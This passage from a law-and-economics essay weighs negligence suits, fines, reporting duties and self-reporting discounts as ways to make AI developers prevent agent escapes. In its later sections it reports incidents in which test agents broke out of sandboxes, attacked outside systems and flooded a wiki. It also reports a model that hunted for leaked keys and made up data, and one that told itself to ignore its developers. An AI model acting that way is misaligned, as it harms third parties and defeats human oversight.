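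Finally, the accuser has to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. The $100 million safeguard in the running example lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, so it would prevent three out of four accidents that happen without it. That is enough for a victim who has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. But a $50 million safeguard might lower the chance only to 2.5%. It would prevent $75 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent under Hand's test. Yet it would prevent only 37.5% of the accidents, so a victim with no better evidence than those odds loses every time, and the developer never pays damages.

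AI may have an advantage over older technologies in this last respect, because engineers can rerun an agent's test hundreds of times, with and without the safeguard. Nobody could repeat the sinking of the *Anna C* with an attendant aboard. Anthropic did something similar to such a rerun when it recreated its worst incident in a simulation. But a victim would need access to the same model, which the developer may never have released.

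### What lawsuits cost, and what that does to deterrence

The best figures on litigation costs come from older and mostly simpler disputes. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2005) uses estimates by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, for American tort suits that ended in 1985. Defendants and the courts paid between $29.2 billion and $35.6 billion. After paying their own lawyers, victims kept between $13.7 billion and $16.4 billion, or a little under half of that.

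Other estimates are similar. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, reports that victims received about 44% of what liability insurers paid out over car accidents, and 37% in asbestos cases. Running ordinary accident insurance sometimes costs less than 10% of what victims receive. Car accidents made up about half of all tort claims in the RAND data, and they seldom require anyone to explain a new technology. A suit over an AI agent would probably be more like the asbestos cases.

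Negligence does not necessarily cost more overall than strict liability. A negligence case costs more to try and is less likely to settle, because the two sides have more to disagree about. But victims bring fewer cases, since a victim who thinks the firm will prove it was careful has no reason to sue. Shavell concludes that we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, analyzed in 1990 how these costs affect the care that firms take. Some victims don't sue because suing would cost more than they lost, so the firm pays nothing for their injuries. Even when a victim wins, the firm usually doesn't have to repay her legal fees. Both effects weaken the firm's incentive to take care, while its own legal bills strengthen it, because the firm can avoid them by preventing accidents. In the later model that Hylton and Miceli built on this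 work, a strictly liable firm takes reasonable care only if its expected legal bills are at least as large as the losses of the victims who never sue.

The same thing can happen under negligence. Suppose that $3 billion of the damage from the $5 billion accident falls on thousands of small businesses, none of which lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The careless developer then expects to pay only $2 billion in damages per accident, or an average of $80 million a year, so it leaves out the $100 million safeguard. It would add the safeguard only if its own legal bills reached $500 million per accident.

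Another weakness of negligence is that the threat of a suit can't keep every developer careful when proof is expensive. Suppose that a victim has lost $50 million and would have to spend $20 million to prove her case. Suing is worthwhile only if she has at least a 40% chance of winning. If she believes that nearly all developers are careful, she won't spend the money, even if the one that harmed her was careless. But if nobody sues, careless developers pay no damages, and some developers will stop taking care.

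Hylton and Miceli's estimates suggest that ordinary damages are about enough to make injurers take reasonable care, although damages would have to be roughly double the harm to make injurers bear its full cost, including victims' legal expenses. Ordinary damages can be enough partly because careless injurers also pay for harm that care would not have prevented. In the running example, a developer without the safeguard owes $200 million a year in expected damages, although the safeguard would have prevented only $150 million of the harm. The developer can therefore still have enough reason to add the safeguard if some victims never sue. Hylton and Miceli call their estimates preliminary, and averages drawn largely from car crashes are a poor guide to harms that victims may not notice.

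The cost of proving negligence hardly matters for the largest accidents. Spending $20 million to establish who should pay for $5 billion of damage adds 0.4% to the cost of the accident. The cost of proof is a serious obstacle when the harm is small or hasn't happened yet, as in most AI incidents so far.

As with the polluted stream, small losses can go unchallenged even when a suit would greatly benefit the public. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer is certain to cause $100 of harm unless he spends $1 on a precaution that cuts the chance of harm to 1%. The victim doesn't sue because it would cost her $200, and society loses $100. If the injurer knew that she would sue anyway, he would take the precaution, and the expected total cost would fall to $4. Possible remedies include paying victims to sue and leaving the case to an attorney general.

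Lawsuits can also leave society worse off, even when they lead an injurer to take care. Hylton and Miceli describe an injurer who can spend $20 to lower the chance of a $100 loss from 75% to 25%. If the victim can't sue, he does nothing and the expected loss is $75. If she can, and each side would spend $61 on the case, he takes the precaution, but the expected total of care, harm and legal fees is slightly higher, at $75.50. A state that sued over every minor escape could end up in the same position.

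### When a written rule is cheaper

The usual way to compare a specific rule with a general standard such as "reasonable care" comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. He argues that a rule costs more to create, because lawmakers have to study the problem in advance, but a standard costs more to apply, because firms have to work out what it requires and a court has to decide afterward whether they were right. A rule therefore makes more sense the more often the same question comes up.

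Suppose a rule on sandboxes costs $30 million to write and $2 million per developer to check, while a negligence case costs $20 million per developer. The rule costs more than litigation if there is one developer ($32 million versus $20 million), but less if there are two ($34 million versus $40 million). However, if the court in the first case settles what a sandbox needs, later cases might cost only $5 million each.

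| Developers to judge | Written rule | Separate negligence cases | Negligence cases after a clear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $34 million | $40 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $200 million | $65 million |

If there are five developers, a rule and a good precedent cost the same. A precedent is in effect a rule that a court has written, and the first defendant pays much of the cost. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and if the parties settle, the next case costs $20 million again.

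The table also applies only if someone wants to judge every developer. Negligence suits happen only after accidents, and five careless developers, each with a 4% annual risk, would have one accident every five years on average. The courts would spend about $4 million a year on these cases, less than the $10 million a year it would cost to inspect all five developers. But the rule is cheaper for an official who wants to know whether each developer is careful before anyone gets hurt.

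The largest omission is the possibility that the rule is wrong. For five developers, the rule saves $60 million compared with separate negligence cases. Forcing the $100 million safeguard on one developer whose models are too limited to need it wastes more than that in a single year. Requiring the wrong precaution is worse still. The five developers cause $1 billion of expected harm a year without the right safeguard, and with it the remaining harm and the safeguards together cost $750 million. If every developer satisfied the rule but left the real weakness in place, officials would certify the result as safe while society lost the $250 million a year that the right safeguard would have saved.

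Courts make mistakes too, but a bad verdict directly affects one developer, while a bad rule affects all of them until someone changes it. Rules are therefore better suited to precautions whose value hardly varies between developers, such as keeping logs that agents can't erase. A standard may be worth its higher cost for sandbox design.

### Heat at work

American workplace safety law uses both methods. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes specific standards for many dangers. For the rest, it relies on the "general duty clause" of a 1970 statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

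To support a citation under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. OSHA settles most of these questions in advance when it writes a specific standard. To enforce that standard, it needs to prove only that the standard applied, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or could have known of the violation.

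OSHA has no federal heat standard, so it has relied on the general duty clause to cite employers for heat hazards, according to Foley & Lardner's *Looking into 2026*. In 2012 a temporary worker collapsed on a roof in Ohio and later died of heat stroke. OSHA cited the roofing company, but in 2019 the commission that reviews such citations threw the case out, ruling that OSHA had proved neither that the conditions were a serious enough hazard nor that the company had neglected a feasible remedy. The case had taken almost seven years, and OSHA would have to prove the same things again in the next one.

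The standard OSHA proposed in August 2024 would make such cases much simpler. Employers would have to provide water and a place to cool down once the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 80°F. At 90°F they would also have to give workers a paid 15-minute break every two hours. An inspector could check most of this with a weather report and a work schedule.

More than two years later, the standard is still a proposal. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health scientists, reports that OSHA plans to publish a supplemental proposal in December 2026 and take "final action" in October 2027. Congress may intervene before then with a House bill that would forbid OSHA to finalize the proposal or any "substantially similar standard", according to Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026). Garza (2026) notes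 in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can* that the United States had just had its hottest July on record.

OSHA has expanded enforcement under the old clause while there is no final standard. It revised its national program of heat inspections on April 10, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending*. The program now runs through 2031, as Occupational Health & Safety reported in June. Inspectors will still give priority to workplaces where heat has already sickened or killed someone. It is unclear how often they will arrive unannounced before anyone falls ill or dies, according to Sidley's *Hot Off the Press* (2026).

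Dickinson argues that procedural requirements have made rules so slow and risky to write that agencies increasingly avoid them and govern through guidance and individual enforcement actions instead. If he is right, the money spent on a rule is a poor measure of how hard it is to make. California might find $30 million for a sandbox rule fairly easily, but the rule could take five years to write, and developers' methods would change in that time.

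Heat also shows how a rule can miss its target. The heat index assumes people are in the shade, so a roofer in full sun may be in danger at a heat index that looks safe. Another measure, wet bulb globe temperature, also accounts for sun and wind. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) suggests that an employer's choice of measure may matter more than the regulation. Laws that identify dangerous AI models by computing power have much the same problem.

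### Fines before anyone is hurt

An official who acts before an accident has no victim to report it and no damage to trace, so he has to find the carelessness himself. Suppose that the state has a one-in-five chance of investigating a developer in a given year, and a one-half chance of proving that it left out the $100 million safeguard. The developer then has a one-in-ten chance of paying. It will buy the safeguard only if

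1/5 × 1/2 × fine ≥ $100 million,

so the fine has to be at least $1 billion. At the $2,500 per violation that the UCL allows, that is 400,000 violations.

Hylton and Miceli trace the idea of dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. They warn against applying it mechanically to private suits, because larger awards attract more plaintiffs. If one victim in ten sues and the court multiplies damages by ten, all ten may sue, and the injurer will then pay ten times too much. A state attorney general can use the simple formula more safely because he controls how many cases he brings.

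| Chance of investigation each year | Chance of proof | Fine needed | Violations at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | $1 billion | 400,000 |
| 20% | 100% | $500 million | 200,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $200 million | 80,000 |
| 100% | 100% | $100 million | 40,000 |

Inspecting every developer each year lowers the necessary fine more than perfect proof does, because in this example an investigation is less likely to happen than to succeed. Annual inspection is realistic because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But even with perfect enforcement, it would take 40,000 violations to reach the necessary fine at the UCL's rate. A court might find that many by counting misleading messages to the public, as one did in the pelvic-mesh case. It is hard to see how a missing safeguard could amount to 40,000 violations unless the court counted every test the developer ran without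 it.

Wrongful findings raise the fine needed to deter negligence. If one investigation in ten wrongly condemned a careful developer, the fine would have to be $1.25 billion, and each careful developer would expect to lose $25 million a year to mistakes. Judges may reasonably hesitate to impose a billion-dollar penalty on a company that has hurt nobody, particularly when the evidence is uncertain. An injunction requiring the safeguard is therefore more promising than a fine when the harm hasn't happened. The state still has to prove its case, but it doesn't need a penalty large enough to make up for the developers it fails to catch.

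### Cheaper proof, and more mistakes

Courts and legislatures can make carelessness easier to prove in several ways. These differ in which part of the proof they replace and which careful firms they are likely to hurt.

**Breach of a statute.** If a legislature has said what care requires, a court can treat breaking the statute as negligence. In a 1920 New York case, a man was driving his buggy at night without the lights the law required when a car hit it and killed him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. The car's driver still had to show that the missing lights had contributed to the collision.

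California presumes negligence when someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. SB 53 and similar laws might support such a presumption, but they are aimed at catastrophes, so a court might not apply them to an ordinary break-in. The presumption is also useful only if the statute requires the right things. A developer with an excellent sandbox could look negligent because one of its documents was outdated. If a developer filed perfect documents about a poor sandbox, the plaintiff would still have to prove negligence without the presumption.

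**Inference from the accident.** In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man who was walking past a flour dealer's shop when a barrel fell on him from an upper window. He couldn't say what the dealer's workers had done wrong. The court held that he didn't need to, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Modern courts allow this inference when the accident is a kind that normally results from negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

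OpenAI certainly controlled the test in July. Whether an escape normally means carelessness depends on what share of developers are careful. In the running example, a careless developer has a 4% yearly risk of an accident and a careful one 1%. If half of all developers are careless, they cause 80% of accidents, so inferring carelessness from an accident is usually right, but if only one in ten is careless, they cause about 31% and the inference is usually wrong. OpenAI could dispute the inference by repeating that every major lab faces the same challenge.

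**Reversed burdens of proof.** A court can also presume that the developer was careless and leave it to prove otherwise, which moves the cost to the party that has the records. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California did something close to this for a patient who woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and couldn't say who had hurt him, so the court required the doctors and nurses who had cared for him to explain what had happened.

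Reversing the burden of proof can greatly change developers' incentives. If victims can prove carelessness only 40% of the time, a careless developer expects to pay $80 million a year, less than the $100 million safeguard. If the burden is reversed, and careful developers can document their care after 60% of their accidents while careless ones never can, the careless developer expects to pay the full $200 million. The careful one pays $100 million for the safeguard and expects to pay another $20 million for accidents in which it can't prove its care, so care is now much cheaper than carelessness.

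That $20 million is the cost of wrongful findings. It doesn't discourage the safeguard, but it could lead a developer to cancel a useful model that earns little. The developer can reduce this cost by keeping better records, which wouldn't help if a court applied the inference from the accident too rigidly. Yao's proposal to make reliable logging part of a developer's duty would work well with a reversed burden.

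**Compelled disclosure.** Requiring a developer to hand over its records is less likely to produce wrongful findings, because it adds evidence instead of replacing it. American courts already order extensive disclosure once a lawsuit begins. But innocent developers have to pay to search millions of records and may have to reveal how their security works. Plaintiffs with weak cases can use that expense to extract a settlement. Disclosure also needs a penalty for refusal, and courts usually assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. A developer whose logs were destroyed by accident, or by its own agents, could then lose a case it would have won with complete logs.

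The cheapest standard to prove is one that the developer has published. If its safety framework promises to investigate every escape within a day, the accuser only has to show that it didn't. Courts commonly admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they don't treat them as conclusive.

They are right to be cautious. Suppose one developer promises a safeguard that costs $180 million and prevents only $150 million of harm, then drops it. It has broken its word but hasn't been negligent. Another developer promises nothing and leaves out the $100 million safeguard it should have bought. A court that relied on frameworks alone would find the first negligent and clear the second. Deception law can fairly hold the first developer to its statement, since people may have relied on it. In a negligence case, a framework is better used as evidence of what the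 developer thought feasible, and one developer's promises can help show what its competitors could have done.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, combines disclosure with presumptions. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but the victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a complex AI system, that can be almost as expensive as proving negligence.

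A victim who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

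The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the victim shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complicated. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Much will depend on how national courts interpret "excessive", since almost any claim about a frontier model is technically complicated. If they read it broadly, the directive would come close to reversing the burden of proof, with the same risk to manufacturers whose products were sound but hard to explain.

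The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests.

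A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which companies as well as individuals could have brought. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If a victim proved fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did, as long as this was reasonably likely. That presumption would have helped a victim who could prove that a developer omitted a worthwhile safeguard but could not prove that the safeguard would have stopped the attack.

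The victim would still have had to prove the fault itself in most cases, so the proposal would not have made it cheaper to establish the standard of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that suffers a break-in like the one in July must therefore rely on its own country's negligence law and whatever help with proof that law provides.

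## Whether punishing one firm makes the others safer or quieter

The easiest evidence of carelessness to get is often a firm's own account of what went wrong. If a state wins a case built on such an account, competitors might take more care, or they might write down and publish less. Economists have measured the increase in care in several industries and found it surprisingly large. But they mostly studied dangers that inspectors can see or that firms must measure every month, which are harder to hide than an AI agent's escape.

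### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tested whether large American pulp and paper mills broke their water pollution limits less often after regulators fined any mill in their state. It followed 217 mills, which had to report their pollution every month, and allowed for differences between mills and for how often inspectors visited. Regulators fined these mills only 24 times between 1988 and 1996, and the average fine was $48,000.

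Fining one mill reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year and about 27% in the year after that. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, so they watch what happens to their neighbors. Regulators left most violations unpunished, so each fine was informative. OpenAI's competitors could learn from a California victory in the same way.

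The 64% reduction was from a low base, since only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. The estimate also rests on few fines, all from eight of the 23 authorities in the sample. And because the mills reported their own pollution, a fine could have led them to falsify their reports. Shimshack and Ward compared months when an inspector was present with months when none was, and found no sign of false reporting, even after recent fines. Mill employees could go to jail for falsifying a report, which probably deterred them.

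A later study, *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017), covered 489 large plants, including refineries, steelworks and chemical plants as well as paper mills. Regulators fined 86 of them a total of 144 times between 1996 and 2006. A fine again reduced pollution at other plants in the same state, even in different industries. But pollution rose at plants in the same industry up to 600 miles away in other states, where a different regulator was in charge. By the economists' rough calculation, this increase offset as much as 70% of the improvement within the state.

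The likely reason is competition. Stricter enforcement raises a plant's production costs, so plants elsewhere take some of its business and pollute more. Evans and colleagues also simulated ten competing plants, with stricter enforcement against only one. If the other nine did not expect stricter enforcement too, they increased their pollution by nearly as much as the first plant reduced its own.

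California can threaten any developer that does business in the state, so OpenAI's main American competitors have a reason to be careful as well as a chance to win its customers. Developers in China could also win those customers, but they face little of that threat. How many customers OpenAI loses depends on the remedy. It would probably lose few if it were ordered to repair a sandbox, but it could lose many under a long ban on new models like the one Florida wants.

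### Names in the local newspaper

In 2009 the workplace safety agency OSHA adopted a national rule to issue a press release about any inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first is likely to appear in the local newspaper. If workplaces near the first then become safer than those near the second, publicity is the likely cause.

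The other firms did become safer. In a working paper, Johnson (2017) found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. OSHA's inspectors counted the violations, so employers could not have produced that drop just by keeping quiet. Serious accidents also fell.

The most quoted result is that one OSHA press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. The working paper gave a minimum of 40, which shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Johnson told Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that the 210 figure required some assumptions, and mentioned about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles after each release. In a presentation, Johnson (2022) estimated that workplaces within that distance improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one.

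The total is large mainly because the news reaches so many workplaces. If publicity about OpenAI had the same effect on each of its four main competitors, the combined effect would equal that of only three inspections. That might still be valuable, because a frontier developer can do far more harm than a typical workplace, but a multiplier as large as OSHA's is unlikely.

Publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson attributes this to employers' fear that their workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. This may be why publicity changed behavior at these workplaces when formal notices did nothing at the paper mills. A developer's engineers also have bargaining power, since they are hard to replace. But they are not the likely victims of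 an escaped agent, and the people whose networks it attacks have no such leverage.

### How a regulator chooses its targets

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied whether regulators choose their targets well. They ran an experiment on 960 industrial plants with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some of the plants, they doubled the inspection rate and made the regulator assign the extra visits at random.

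Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, the economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

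The experiment did not test whether punishing one plant changes the others, but it does support letting officials concentrate on the firms they most suspect. The advantage depends on officials having some idea which firms are dangerous, and even in Gujarat the regulator's information was poor. A state attorney general learns about AI accidents mainly from developers' announcements and from victims who notice an attack. If he chooses targets on that basis, he will tend to investigate candid developers and those with alert victims, while developers that keep quiet will look safe.

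### When secrecy costs less than safety

A developer can lower its expected damages by having fewer accidents or by making outsiders less likely to hear about them. In the running example, the $100 million safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 4% to 1%. Suppose outsiders learn of 75% of accidents, and before California's victory they could prove fault in 40% of those. The chance that the developer has to pay after an accident, *q*, is then 30%. The victory raises the chance of proving fault to 80%, and *q* to 60%.

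Suppose a careless developer could spend $35 million a year to halve the chance that outsiders learn of an accident, for instance by keeping fewer logs and having its lawyers handle every incident.

| Developer's choice | Yearly cost before the victory | Yearly cost after the victory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the safeguard and stay open | $60 million | $120 million |
| Leave out the safeguard and pay for secrecy | $65 million | $95 million |
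| Buy the safeguard | $100 million | $100 million |

Before California's victory, the developer's cheapest choice is to be careless and open. The victory doubles the threat the developer faces, and it responds by becoming secretive while remaining careless, because that is now the cheapest choice.

A separate $400 million penalty for hiding accidents would make the safeguard the cheapest choice. Even with the extra secrecy, a hidden accident comes to light in 1.5% of years, so the penalty would add an average of $6 million a year to the cost of secrecy.

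The example may exaggerate how attractive secrecy is, because a developer needs its own logs to find out why an agent misbehaved, and former employees can reveal what it hides. But none of the studies of mills and workplaces directly measured whether punishment makes firms more secretive, because the firms in them had little opportunity to hide information. They are therefore better evidence that competitors notice a punishment than that AI developers would respond by becoming safer.

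### A discount for confessing

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a state can get offenders to report themselves, without making offenses more attractive, by fining those who confess slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent.

Suppose the fine for letting an agent escape is $50 million, and the state discovers one in five of the escapes that developers don't report. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $10 million per escape. If the state charges $9.9 million for a reported escape, the developer saves money by reporting it. The developer still has almost as much reason to prevent escapes, because each one costs it nearly $10 million. The state no longer has to investigate the developers that confess, and it learns of every escape instead of one in five, so it can warn the victims.

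Without the discount, a developer that confessed would pay five times what it could expect to pay by saying nothing. That is the reason for the discount, even though it may look unfair that a developer that confesses pays a fifth of what a silent one pays if caught.

The state controls only part of the cost of confessing, however. Suppose a developer also loses $15 million in private claims and departing customers once an escape becomes public. Reporting then costs at least $15 million, while silence costs an expected 20% × ($50 million + $15 million) = $13 million, so the developer stays silent even if the state waives the whole fine.

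| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Highest fine at which reporting is no more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $10 million | $10 million |
| Fine and $15 million of private losses | $13 million | None |
| Same, but the state discovers 40% of hidden escapes | $26 million | $11 million |
| Same, but the fine for a hidden escape is $100 million | $23 million | $8 million |

So leniency may not be enough. The state may also have to discover more of what developers hide, or punish hiding more severely.

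A second problem is that a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. In the simple version without private losses, suppose that searching the logs costs $1 million and has a one-in-two chance of finding an escape. A developer that doesn't search expects to pay $5 million in fines. One that searches and reports what it finds pays $1 million for the search, plus the reduced fine if it finds an escape. It gains from searching only if the reduced fine is below $8 million. A fine of $9.9 million would encourage developers to report escapes they already knew about but discourage them from searching for others.

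### Pilots and polluters

American aviation reduces penalties more for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

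The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the senders' names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as the violation did not involve a crime or an accident and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

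NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people do use the system, but it is much harder to say how many accidents it prevents. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, and better equipment and training have also made flying safer. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was missing much of the value of a similar program for airline employees because it did too little to look for national trends in the reports.

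Airlines, whose position is closer to an AI developer's, have their own disclosure program. The FAA usually doesn't fine an airline that discloses a violation before the agency finds it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its planes had missed required inspections for cracks, but it kept flying them, and an FAA supervisor let it. After two FAA inspectors exposed this, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine and settled for $7.5 million. Reducing penalties for firms that disclose a violation can let them continue it if nobody checks that the danger has ended.

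Under an audit policy in place since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. If the company found the violation by chance, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and the EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Under a similar policy for AI, a developer that reported leaving out the $100 million safeguard could still owe the $100 million.

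Researchers disagree about how much the policy achieves. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In 2011 they found that facilities that reported violations went on to comply better and pollute less.

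These results are reasonably consistent. Companies admit violations when they think the regulator is watching, and they prefer to admit minor ones. Even so, admitting a violation can be a sign that a company has started to take compliance seriously.

NASA's method of removing names from reports would work badly for AI. It can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report that hundreds of agents had attacked a site for sharing models would identify the developer at once. Confidential reports to a regulator therefore seem more realistic than anonymous ones. An AI program modeled on the EPA's would not have reduced any penalty for OpenAI over the July attack, because Hugging Face discovered it first. The incidents Anthropic found by searching its own tests would have been more likely to qualify for a reduction.

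### What the developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI made its announcement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. On July 30, after a review of more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The next major disclosure came from outsiders. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DseWiki, the German programmers' site, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*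 (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Another model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developers.

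OpenAI also announced a voluntary procedure that lets any employee flag an incident. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties and so are the most likely to have victims, will take longer and have no fixed deadline.

By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its models. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) links these incidents to the company's growing legal exposure. An organization that receives a warning can use it to secure its network, but it also learns whom it could sue.

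### How plaintiffs used the disclosures

California built part of its case on OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Florida and Arkansas cite such incidents in their public nuisance claims, according to Vinyas. The nonprofits' complaint against five developers opens with incidents from the two that had disclosed the most.

A company's explanation of an incident can be as useful to a plaintiff as the incident. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it attributed its incidents partly to having lacked sufficient security controls to catch them. The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence generally doesn't protect a company's own statement about what was wrong before the repairs. A cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to announce the new controls and say nothing about the old ones.

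### Did lawsuits make developers less candid?

The lawsuits can be read as punishing disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the two developers that had disclosed containment failures by July, and at least eleven states have sued one of them, OpenAI. Lawyers at Google, Meta and SpaceX may conclude from this that a thorough search of old test logs isn't worth the risk. If so, the public will lose the information it needs to prevent the next attack, and the suits will make the whole industry more dangerous.

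On the other reading, there was never much voluntary disclosure to lose. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident only after others had made them public, and it waited up to eleven months to disclose some of the rest. The public learned of the 80 losses of control through the state's investigation. Vinyas also doubts that OpenAI's posts about transparency are in good faith if the company really did stonewall the state. That doesn't quite follow, since a company can sincerely want to share technical lessons with the public and still resist giving its files to an opponent in court. But OpenAI's conduct does suggest that it chose which failures to share.

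The order of events before November favors the second reading. Between June and October, at least nine states sued OpenAI and California began investigating it. OpenAI disclosed more as this pressure grew, much as facilities reported their own violations to the EPA after regulators visited them. The other large developers were already silent in July, so their silence can't have been a reaction to the later suits over escaped agents. They may have feared such suits in advance, though, and outsiders can't count the incidents they didn't disclose.

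Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that trouble at one developer can make another one safer. Anthropic published the results of its own review nine days after OpenAI's announcement. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic has since built that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic's monitoring of recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, although models had exploited some faulty settings. But Anthropic was also responding to its own incidents, and nobody had yet punished OpenAI for the attack, so publicity may have been enough to prompt these changes without punishment.

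It is too early to see the effect of California's suit. On the day the state filed it, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The company must have arranged this beforehand, so the suit can't have caused it, although the expectation of a suit might have. A drop in disclosures would also take time to show. Under OpenAI's own targets, an incident it began investigating on November 16 might not have become public until December 3. What the other developers do will be more useful evidence, especially whether any that have so far said nothing publish reviews of their old tests.

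### What a duty to report would need

A legal duty to report removes the advantage of silence only if it covers the right events and the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

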